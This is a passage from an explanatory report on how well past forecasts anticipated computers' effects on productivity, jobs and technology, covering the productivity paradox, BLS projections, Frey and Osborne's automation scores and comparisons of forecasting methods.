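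Computers seemed to be at an early stage of the same process. They provided 0.56% of the services American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electric power had through factories by around 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed. David also thought that personal computers had delayed the reorganization. They replaced machines built for a single task, such as word processors, and many firms used them as little more than terminals for their old mainframes.

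Triplett rejected the comparison with electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and the price of electricity had never fallen at anything like that rate. A mill that ran on water power had no reason to switch to electricity while water was cheaper, but offices soon replaced their mechanical calculators with computers. Triplett argued that firms had therefore computerized their most valuable tasks first, and that each further use was worth less. If so, there was no reason to expect a large delayed gain in productivity.

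David replied that the price of the service mattered more than the price of the hardware. Sichel estimated that the price of computer services fell only 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, close to the 7% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. Software had grown so large that it used up much of the hardware's extra speed. The pace of change depended mostly on how quickly firms could reorganize, and cheap equipment did not speed that up much. This last point is the most convincing because it also explains why many ERP projects took years to produce benefits.

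### The surge and the slowdown

American productivity growth sped up around 1995, while this argument was still going on. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2013) later used growth accounting to measure how much information technology contributed. Their figures cover businesses outside farming, so they differ slightly from Triplett's.

| Contribution to productivity growth, in percentage points a year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
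|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology for workers to use | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Efficiency gains in making it | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Productivity growth almost doubled after 1995, and information technology directly accounted for just under half of the increase. After 2004, information technology's contribution fell below its pre-1995 level, and productivity growth returned to exactly its pre-1995 rate. The 2008 financial crisis can't have started the slowdown, which began several years earlier.

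The other half of the surge is harder to explain. It came mainly from industries that do not make computers, where total factor productivity grew quickly between 1995 and 2004 and then almost stopped growing. If computers made that growth possible by letting those industries reorganize, as David's account suggests, then computers caused more than half of the surge.

Retailing was one such industry. *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (DeLong 2003) discusses a McKinsey Global Institute study that credited the industry's productivity gains to better management at Wal-Mart and the pressure this put on competitors. DeLong objected that Wal-Mart's founder had credited hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computers and satellites, which gave store managers detailed figures on their own stores. Both explanations can be true, because the data were useful only to managers who acted on them.

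Western Europe's experience also suggests that management mattered. Firms there could buy the same computers as American firms, but labor productivity growth in the region slowed after 1995, from about 2.4% to 1.5% a year. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) found that American-owned firms operating in Britain got larger productivity gains from information technology than other firms there, and attributed much of the difference to how American firms managed their staff.

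*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against crediting computers with faster productivity growth in the industries that use them. They compared American manufacturing industries that used computers heavily with those that used them less. Once they left out the industries that make computers, they found little sign of faster productivity growth among the heavy users after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling and employment was falling even more quickly. If computers had made these industries much more efficient, their costs and prices should have dropped and their sales grown.

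The study covers only manufacturing, though, and most computers were in services. It shows that heavy computer use did not reliably raise productivity, but it does not rule out large gains in shops, warehouses and banks.

Some economists argued that the slowdown after 2004 was another measurement error, because official figures leave out the value of free online services such as search and maps. Chad Syverson tested this in 2017. He calculated that American output would have been nearly $3 trillion higher in 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate. Even generous estimates of the free services' value came to far less than that.

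### The J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, combines the ideas of delay and mismeasurement. A new technology needs complementary investment in training, reorganization and new processes before it yields benefits. Statisticians mostly treat this spending as a running cost, so they count the hours spent on the work but not the value it creates.

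Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million worth of goods a year. It installs computers and has ten of the workers spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has created a better way of working. The next year the ten return to production, and the firm makes $11 million worth of goods. Measured productivity jumps by 22%, more than twice the real improvement of 10%. On a graph, the dip and the climb look like the letter J.

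Brynjolfsson had described part of this problem in his 1993 review. He pointed out that firms wrote off software and training in the year they bought them, although the benefits lasted for years. If such spending kept rising, each year's costs would hide the benefits of the previous year's spending. American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999, but they still treat most training and reorganization as costs.

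Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the missing investment partly from share prices, reasoning that investors value a firm's know-how even when it is not recorded in its accounts. They calculated that total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure in 2004 and 15.9% higher in 2017. These estimates depend on investors having valued firms correctly, which they did not do around 2000.

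Even if the estimates are right, they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The gap between the two figures widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year, while official total factor productivity growth fell by more than one point.

### Who forecast the surge?

Rivlin and Litan (2001) wrote in *The Economy and the Internet* that virtually nobody, inside or outside government, had expected the productivity surge. Alice Rivlin, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, told a conference that year that economists had "abysmal track records" on such questions, having also missed the slowdown of 1973 (*The "New Economy"*).

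Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, came closest to predicting the productivity surge. In July 1996, when published figures still showed weak productivity growth, he told Congress that computers and telecommunications were bringing a "once-in-a-century" change to the American economy. But he gave no number or date. A year later, the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned that the country might face a long transition before computers raised productivity. The surge had already begun by then, but it was not yet clear from the figures.

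By 2001 forecasters were arguing about how long the faster productivity growth would last. DeLong and Summers (2001), in *The 'New Economy'*, noted that productivity had grown by about 1% a year around 1990, 2% in the mid-1990s and 3% in the late 1990s. A forecaster could therefore predict 2% (the average), 3% (the latest figure) or 4% (if the trend continued). They chose the higher end. Robert Gordon was the leading pessimist, and official forecasters were in between.

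| Forecast | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 2000 | Gains largely confined to the computer industry itself | Wrong until 2004, much closer afterwards |
| Congressional and White House budget offices, 2001 | Growth slows to about 2% a year by 2010 | About 2% a year in 2005–10 |
| DeLong and Summers, 2001 | Growth probably as fast as in the late 1990s or faster | Between 2% and 2.5% a year in 2001–11 |
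| DeLong, 2002 | At least 2.8% a year for about ten years | About 2% a year in 2002–12 |

The budget offices made the most accurate forecast, which was close to the simple average of the three. They underestimated growth in the first half of the decade, but they were right that the surge would not last. DeLong's forecast was 0.8 percentage points a year too high, and the error compounded. By 2012 output per hour was about 7% lower than his forecast implied.

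DeLong reasoned that a fast-improving industry adds to national growth in proportion to its share of spending. If its costs fall by 10% a year relative to everything else, it adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth when it accounts for 3% of spending, and 0.6 points when it accounts for 6%. American spending on information technology had risen from about 1% of national output in 1960 to between 5% and 6% in 2000, and DeLong expected it to keep rising as prices fell. He and Summers knew its share might not keep rising. The price of artificial light had fallen a thousandfold over two centuries, yet households now spend a smaller share of their income on it, so it no longer adds much to growth.

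After 2000 the share of output spent on information technology stopped rising, and after about 2004 the technology's prices fell more slowly. DeLong had argued that growth could return to its old rate only if progress in computing slowed drastically, spending on it collapsed or its usefulness dropped to almost nothing. None of these happened to that extent. But he had also assumed that gains in the rest of the economy would continue, and they largely stopped. Shops and warehouses can reorganize around computers once. They keep the improvement, but the growth rate then falls back.

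### Litan and Rivlin on the internet

In *Projecting the economic impact of the Internet* (2001), Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin estimated that the internet would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for about five years. They had asked specialists in eight sectors how much firms could save by copying the most advanced users. According to the news site CIOL, the savings totaled $125 billion to $251 billion over five years. That is 1.25% to 2.5% of output in a $10 trillion economy, or 0.25% to 0.5% for each of the five years.

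They expected most of the gains to come from routine work such as invoicing and ordering, not from online shops. One study behind the estimate projected that manufacturers could cut costs by 1 to 2% over five years. It started from Cisco's savings of more than 5% and assumed most firms would fall well short of that. Another suggested that American health care could save $20 billion a year by processing insurance claims online.

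Productivity grew by about 3% a year between 2000 and 2005, slightly faster than in the late 1990s, so the estimate could be right. But nobody can tell how fast it would have grown without the internet, and Rivlin and Litan warned that most of the savings would be impossible to attribute to the internet alone. In the health care example, insurers now receive nearly all claims electronically, yet the cost of running American health insurance has risen because cheaper claims processing did not make the system simpler.

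Still, the estimate was modest and specific about where the gains would come from, while many people at the time were promising permanently faster economic growth.

### Was Gordon right?

Gordon had argued that the gains from information technology were largely confined to the industry that made it, and he ranked the internet only thirteenth among the major innovations of the previous century. He looked wrong for the next four years, as productivity grew quickly in retailing, wholesaling and other industries that used computers without making them, but growth then fell back.

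Gordon's broader claim has held up better. Electricity, running water and the car engine changed the economy for half a century, while the productivity surge from computers lasted about nine years. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he forecast that output per hour would grow by only 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. Output per hour in the business sector has so far grown somewhat faster, but the forecast period has fourteen years left.

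### Did the delay account predict anything?

David's comparison of computers with electricity became famous after 1995 because it seemed to have predicted the surge, but David did not claim that it had. In his 2000 paper, he wrote that the comparison had been a good reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but that it did not show that a surge had to come or when one would.

To predict the date of a computer productivity surge from David's analogy with electrification, a forecaster would have had to choose when the computer age began, and the theory provides no basis for that choice. David counted from the microprocessor, which appeared in 1971, and compared it with Edison's inventions of 1876–81. On that basis, the factory surge that began in 1919 corresponds to a computer surge beginning between about 2009 and 2014, when productivity growth was very weak. Counting from 1951, when the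 first commercial computers went on sale, gives 1989 to 1994, which is much closer to when the surge actually began.

David also showed that a cost-saving technology gives its biggest boost to productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread. Computers had not reached that point by 1995. Even in 1997, by his own extrapolation, they provided less than 38% of the services firms got from their equipment. Much of the surge also came from making computers and buying more of them, which requires no reorganization.

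The idea that computers pay off only after a firm has retrained its staff and changed how it works held up better for individual firms. It implies that the measured benefit should grow with time. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in 2003 with data on 527 large American firms. Over one year, computers raised output by roughly as much as they cost. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large.

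## How accurate were official job projections and automation-risk scores?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has usually correctly predicted which broad kinds of work would grow, but its projections for individual occupations have been only slightly more accurate than simple benchmarks. Automation-risk scores, which rate how easily machines could take over each job, have been even less useful for predicting which jobs would shrink.

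### How the Bureau projects an occupation

BLS publishes new ten-year projections every year. Students and career counsellors use them to choose training, and state agencies use them when deciding which courses to fund, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its economists work from the whole economy down to the single occupation:

1. They project the labor force and total output, assuming roughly full employment in the target year.
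2. They estimate what households, firms, governments and foreign customers will buy. Input-output analysis, the method Leontief and Duchin used, then gives the output of each industry.
3. They estimate how many workers each industry will need to produce that output.
4. They multiply each industry's employment by its staffing pattern, which is the share of its workers in each occupation, and add up the results.

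Analysts account for technology in the projections mainly by adjusting the staffing patterns when they expect a change. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects advertising managers to make up a smaller share of car dealers' employees as dealers consolidate back-office work.

Suppose insurers employ a million people, 5% of them claims clerks, and BLS expects the industry's employment to grow by 10%. If its analysts assume the clerks' share will stay the same, they will project 10% growth in clerks, from 50,000 to 55,000. If they think software will cut that share to 4%, they will project a 12% decline, to 44,000.

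Veneri (1997) found that the projections for 1984–95 got the direction of change right for all nine major occupational groups. Unexpected changes in staffing patterns were the largest source of error in the detailed projections, ahead of wrong industry totals, as they had been in earlier evaluations.

### The projections for 2014–24

The Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24. But predicting growth for all 22 major groups would have been right 82% of the time, because 18 of them grew.

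Earlier scores were mostly lower. The Bureau scored its projections at 84% for 2002–12, 78% for 2008–18 and 77% for 2012–22. The latest rise doesn't show that the projections improved, because BLS also changed how it matches old occupational categories to new ones, as the Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) points out.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was less accurate at predicting whether industries would gain or lose jobs. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that BLS got the direction right for 11 of 16 sectors (69%). BLS expected manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government to shrink, but all four grew. It expected mining to grow slightly, but mining was the only sector that lost jobs. Predicting growth in every sector would therefore have been right for 15 of the 16.

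A better test is whether BLS foresaw how the mix of jobs would change. Its evaluators compared the projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share of employment. They added up the gaps between forecast and actual shares across all detailed occupations, which came to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive forecast. Each misplaced worker counts twice in these totals, as a shortfall in one occupation and an excess in another, so BLS put 9.8% of workers in the wrong occupation, compared with about 10.6% for the naive forecast. BLS was closer in 475 occupations and the naive forecast in 345.

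The results for major groups show where the projections helped. The naive forecast assumes no change, so its error equals the change that occurred.

| Major group | Error of the naive forecast, in points of employment share | Error of BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.55 | 0.04 |

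BLS was almost exactly right about doctors and nurses, whose numbers depend heavily on the age of the population. It predicted less than a third of the decline in office work and none of the rise in managers.

BLS also underestimated job growth, which none of these shares measure. It projected that the average occupation would grow by 6.5%, but the actual figure was 12.9%. BLS attributes the difference to the long recovery from the 2008 recession and the rebound after the pandemic. Even so, its projection of total nonfarm employment was only 6% too low, while its naive benchmark was 13% too low.

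Projections are much less accurate at the local level, where a job seeker might want them. The Cleveland Fed compared projected and actual growth for 647 occupations in 36 states. The national projections missed by an average of 28.2 percentage points, although average growth was only 8.3%, and predicted the right direction about 60% of the time. Extending each occupation's 2009–14 trend was worse, missing by an average of 34.7 points and getting the direction right about half the time. States' own projections were no better than the national ones.

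### Why BLS missed the growth of skilled work

BLS was underestimating the growth of managerial jobs as early as 1981. That year it projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28% of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, found that these jobs had accounted for 52% of growth by 1989. Factory operatives, laborers and service workers had accounted for 9%, compared with a projected 34%.

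| Group | Projected growth, 1978–90 | Actual growth, 1978–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | +20% | +57% |
| Professionals | +25% | +42% |
| Machine operators | +14% | −10% |
| Laborers | +17% | −4% |
| All workers | +22.5% | +22.1% |

BLS projected total employment almost exactly but badly misjudged how jobs would be divided among occupations. The error for managers may partly reflect people giving themselves grander titles, but a survey of employers showed nearly the same increase. The choice of survey matters more for professional and technical workers, because the employer survey showed no error in that projection.

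The mistake affected the debate about computers and skill. In the early 1980s, the education researchers Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger used BLS projections to predict that most new jobs would need little education. Instead, employers' demand for graduates grew so fast that the pay gap between graduates and everyone else widened, even as the number of graduates rose.

Bishop and Carter (1990), in *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate*, blamed the method. In the early 1970s, BLS had extended past trends in each industry's staffing patterns, and its average error for 1966–75 was 59% smaller than if it had assumed equal growth for every group. By 1981 it had switched to a new survey with too little history to show trends, so it mostly held the patterns constant. They report that analysts thought of projecting a big change as "going out on a limb". One analyst said they "just left it alone"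 when they knew little about an occupation.

Bishop and Carter then took each major group's share of employment and extended its 1972–1980 trend to 1989. This simple forecast had an average error of 6.5 percentage points, about half the 13.3 points of the BLS projections. A forecast of equal growth for every group would have had an average error of 13.6 points, only slightly worse than the BLS projections.

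The Cleveland Fed found that trends were the worst guide, but it used different data. It extended five years of data for hundreds of small occupations in single states, starting in the middle of a severe recession, while Bishop and Carter extended eight years of data for 12 broad groups in the whole country. Short, noisy trends are poor guides, as Bishop and Carter had warned. They also admitted that their own extrapolation missed the slowdown in clerical jobs, because businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980 and the effect was not yet in the data.

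In their forecast for the 1990s, they expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 71% of employment growth up to 2000, while BLS expected 44%. The household survey suggests the share was roughly 60%, so their forecast was too high but somewhat closer than BLS's.

### Outlooks for individual careers

Most people see these projections in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guide, which long described them in phrases such as "faster than average". The Bureau's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) sorts 338 occupations into six bands, from a decline of 4% or more to growth of 31% or more.

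| Distance between projected and actual band | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Same band | 87 |
| One band away | 100 |
| Two | 74 |
| Three | 49 |
| Four | 16 |
| Five | 12 |

About a quarter of the outlooks were right, and just over half were within one band of the actual outcome. If projections and outcomes had both fallen evenly and at random across the six bands, about 56 would have matched and 19 would have been five bands apart. The outlooks were better than chance, but a student who used them to pick a career took a large risk. In the 12 worst cases, an occupation that BLS expected to grow much faster than average shrank, or one that it expected to shrink grew much faster than average. The same set of projections included the mistaken forecast of more secretaries.

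In the longest test, the 2025 working paper *How Predictable Is Job Destruction?*, the economist Maxim Massenkoff collected occupational outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s and compared them with what later happened to each occupation. The earliest outlooks are descriptions without figures because they predate the Bureau's first numerical projections.

Massenkoff summarized the results in *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money. The third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57% over two decades, and the third with the worst grew by 12%, or about 2.3% a year against 0.6%. BLS's reasoning was sometimes ingenious. It expected more work for archaeologists because highway builders would keep digging up artifacts, and less for barbers because men were growing their hair. But it underestimated the decline in telegraph operators,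 which it thought would probably be too gradual to cause "heavy, prolonged layoffs".

Massenkoff compared the official outlooks with each occupation's existing growth rate, which accounted for most of their success because jobs that were already growing usually kept growing. He said that the official outlook "wins out a little bit" over the trend. Anthropic, the AI company where he now works, was less favorable in a report he contributed to, describing the official forecasts as right about direction but adding little to a straight-line projection of past growth.

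In the same episode, a BLS economist said that the Bureau had been right about growth or decline almost 70% of the time. The figure comes from the Bureau's own evaluations, though people sometimes attribute it to this study. It matches the 69% for industry sectors in 2014–24, not the result for occupations.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

BLS assumes that technology will keep changing at about its past pace. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, asked what would happen if it didn't. In *The Future of Employment* they tried to work out which jobs computers and robots could take over, whatever the trend had been. They proceeded in five steps:

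1. They met other machine-learning researchers at Oxford and went through the task descriptions of 70 occupations. The group marked an occupation 1 if it thought that up-to-date machines with enough data could do all its tasks, and 0 if not. They chose only occupations about which they felt confident.
2. They picked nine measures from O*NET, a US government database of what each job requires. Three concerned physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces. Two concerned creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts. Four concerned dealing with people: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. Frey and Osborne thought that machines would find these hardest.
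3. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 occupations. This is a statistical program that gives jobs with similar measures similar probabilities of being a 1.
4. They applied it to all 702 occupations for which they had data, which gave each a score between 0 and 1.
5. They added up employment in every occupation with a score above 0.7. It came to 47% of American jobs.

The researchers trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one job they had marked 1 and another they had marked 0, it scored the first higher about 90% of the time. The classifier could therefore reproduce the researchers' opinions from nine numbers, but the test couldn't show whether those opinions were correct, and no later step in the calculation could fix them if they were wrong.

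The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 0.7. Lowering an occupation's score from 0.71 to 0.69 would therefore remove all its workers from the total. The figure is neither a given worker's probability of losing a job nor an expected number of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

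Other researchers got far smaller totals from the same starting point. Estimates ranged from 9% to 47%, according to the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), largely because some studies treated whole occupations as automatable and others looked at single tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced the 9% estimate in 2016, using a survey of what individual workers do. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a risk score of 0.98, but only 24% of those clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. People with the same job title do different tasks, and a job often survives because some of its tasks are hard to automate.

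### Did the high-risk jobs disappear?

Some occupations did shrink between 2013 and 2023, while total employment grew by about 15%. The Bureau's survey of employers gives these approximate changes in employment for well-known cases.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Down by more than half |
| Bank tellers | 0.98 | Down by about a third |
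| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | Up by more than a third |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | Up by about a quarter |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | Up by more than a quarter |
| Registered nurses | 0.01 | Up by about a fifth |
| Recreational therapists | 0.003 (lowest of all) | Down by more than a tenth |

Judging the scores requires a comparison across all occupations, because a few examples can support either side. Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland made one in 2019, using American employment from 2013 to 2018. They found that the scores added nothing to an older, simpler measure, the amount of routine work in each job. They also criticized the first step in producing the scores, in which a group of researchers used their own judgement to decide which occupations machines could take over completely.

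In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel collected the occupations that widely cited books and papers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. He compared their growth in 2008–18 with their growth in the previous decade and with the official projections, and found little sign that job losses had sped up or departed from earlier trends. His data stop before the language models of the 2020s, so they can be used to judge the forecasts of the 2010s but not the effects of later technology.

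*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) tested several competing scores against state unemployment office records for 2010–20. No single score predicted which occupations would have more unemployment or more workers leaving their jobs, but a combination of the scores did much better. This suggests that each score measures part of the risk, though someone planning in 2013 could not have known how to combine them.

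Earlier scores for offshoring risk have a similar record. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that firms could move roughly a quarter of American jobs abroad. Anthropic notes that most of those jobs had healthy employment growth ten years later.

Frey and Osborne's reply to such tests is that they measured susceptibility, not job losses. They are right, and journalists who reported that 47% of jobs would vanish had misread them. But they also claimed that machines could potentially do these jobs within perhaps ten or twenty years, which is a forecast of capability that can be tested without employment data. More than thirteen years later, that forecast looks good for telemarketing and much bookkeeping, but poor for restaurant cooks and for roofers, whom they scored at 0.90. It could still improve, since the longer deadline falls in 2033.

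A worker would need separate forecasts of costs, adoption and demand, in addition to the automation-risk scores, to predict whether a job will exist in ten years. Ayres and Miller's survey of what robots could do has the same limitation.

### How newer exposure scores work

Most recent measures start from tasks rather than whole occupations. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET by their exposure to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

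Anthropic combined these ratings with records of how people use its model, Claude, to produce a measure it calls "observed exposure". A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Uses that fully automate a task get full weight, and uses that help a person do it get half.

Suppose a surveyor spends 50% of the week writing reports, 30% searching property records and 20% visiting sites. A language model could double the speed of the writing by itself, and of the searches with extra software, so the searches count half. Weighting each task by its time gives a theoretical score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. If surveyors use Claude only to help with their reports, that use also counts half, and the observed score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

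Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed coverage, at 75%, and 30% of workers scored zero. Observed coverage includes only use of Claude, so it misses use of other models.

Neither score is a forecast of job losses, because doubling the speed of a task may lead an employer to cut staff or to sell more at a lower price. Anthropic compared its scores with the official projections for 2024–34 and found that BLS expected slightly slower growth in more exposed jobs, with growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of exposure. The theoretical scores had no such relationship with the projections. The agreement between Anthropic's scores and the projections is mildly reassuring, but the projections are themselves forecasts, so it doesn't show whether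 the scores match actual changes in employment.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which rank occupations against one another by theoretical and observed exposure. It published them alongside its *Employment Projections* (2026), in which total employment grows by 3.5% over 2025–35, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. The categories are separate from the projections, so a high ranking does not mean that BLS expects the occupation to shrink.

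### How lists of what computers cannot do go out of date

Every automation-risk score depends on a judgement about which tasks are hard for machines, and these judgements can quickly become outdated. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers were good at work that people could reduce to rules. They gave driving in traffic as one example of work that people could not reduce to rules. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules a driver follows.

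That was a reasonable view at the time. In a desert race for driverless vehicles the same year, the best entry covered less than eight miles of a roughly 140-mile course. But five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005, and in 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven themselves more than 100,000 miles on public roads, with people on board to take over if needed. In 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

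Levy and Murnane were largely right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they did not expect engineers to get around this by training machines on huge numbers of examples. Frey and Osborne cited the driving case as a warning, then made their own list of abilities they thought would protect a job. Originality was on it, so they gave writers and software developers automation-risk scores of about 0.04 and graphic designers 0.08. Ten years later, language models were writing prose and code and image generators were producing illustrations, while robots still struggled in restaurant kitchens.

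A forecast about jobs can be right even if it relies on a mistaken list of tasks that computers can't do. Levy and Murnane expected truck driving to remain human work, and twenty years later the United States had more truck drivers than when they wrote. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of heavy truck drivers grew faster than states had projected, by more than 15 percentage points on average, according to the Cleveland Fed.

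## Which forecasters, methods and horizons did better?

Forecasters who extended measured trends have usually done better than those who relied on opinion, and forecasts about computers have come true more often than forecasts about other technologies. Most of the evidence is about whether and when a technology would arrive. Researchers know much less about who is good at forecasting computers' effects on jobs, firms and productivity, and the little evidence they have suggests that these effects are harder to foresee.

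### Computers and other technologies

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each one from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant that it had not happened yet, and 5 meant "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

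About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rate was about 80% in computers and communications, while none of the other eight fields got much above 50%. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the difference to computing and communications equipment already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

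*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

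These scores are high partly because the rules were lenient. A forecast counted as true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army used it. A technology that arrived long before 2020 also counted, whereas Mullins marks a forecast as wrong if the event happens much too early. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and did not penalize forecasters for missing important technologies. Their results show that people can often name technologies that will exist in 20 or 30 years, but provide little evidence about whether people can predict how widely those technologies will be used.

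### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener are among the few early forecasters who indicated how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

If this means that they were 92.5% sure of each forecast, their calibration was very poor. With 45% coming true, their average squared error (the squared gap between the stated probability and the result) is

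0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.925)² ≈ 0.47.

Someone who knew nothing about technology and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. (For a yes-or-no question, this measure is half the Brier score described earlier, so Anderson's Y2K figure isn't directly comparable.)

However, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that Kahn and Wiener's sentence could also mean that 90–95% of the innovations had "a great likelihood" of happening, which might be anything from about 65% to 90%. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

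Muehlhauser still thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of the list to come true, because they followed it with 25 "less likely" innovations that they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 innovations on the main list were supposed to be more likely, so Kahn and Wiener must have put them above 83%.

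| Confidence in each forecast | Average squared error if 45% come true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 83% | 0.39 |
| 92.5% | 0.47 |

The dispute therefore affects only how overconfident they were, since even 65% was too high. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a general knowledge question were right 70–80% of the time.

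### Technology and its effects

The most direct comparison between forecasts of technology and forecasts of its effects is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which checked predictions Americans made in those years. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

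Forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly linked to accuracy, and their knowledge of the particular field was not linked to it at all. Those who expected things to stay the same were about as accurate as those who expected change.

None of these predictions concerned electronic computers, but later forecasts about computers were also more accurate about the technology than about its effects. For example, mainframes arrived without the predicted mass unemployment, and the internet spread without the predicted rise in trust.

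Economic forecasts also did badly in the 2018 study by Mullins, which checked 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Only 17 of the 91 forecasts about the economy (19%) succeeded, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. This may be because economies are harder to predict, but it may also reflect the methods forecasters used. Across the whole sample, scenarios had a lower hit rate than trends or models. About half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, and only a tenth came from numerical trends.

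### Trends, models, scenarios and panels

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Quantitative trend analysis extends a series of past figures, while qualitative trend analysis extends a pattern without relying mainly on figures. Models calculate an outcome from equations, and scenarios describe how several developments might unfold together. The last column of the table below covers only events that eventually happened and leaves out 12 forecasts with extreme errors.

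| Method | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert panels | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends did clearly better than those based on scenarios or expert panels. They also did better than forecasts from models, but that difference could be due to chance, and the models had a slightly smaller average error.

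The ranking is limited evidence of which methods work best, because each method's forecasts come from only a few documents. All but one of the 61 expert-panel forecasts come from the 1964 RAND study, so the panels' 16% score is essentially that study's score. All the qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA report.

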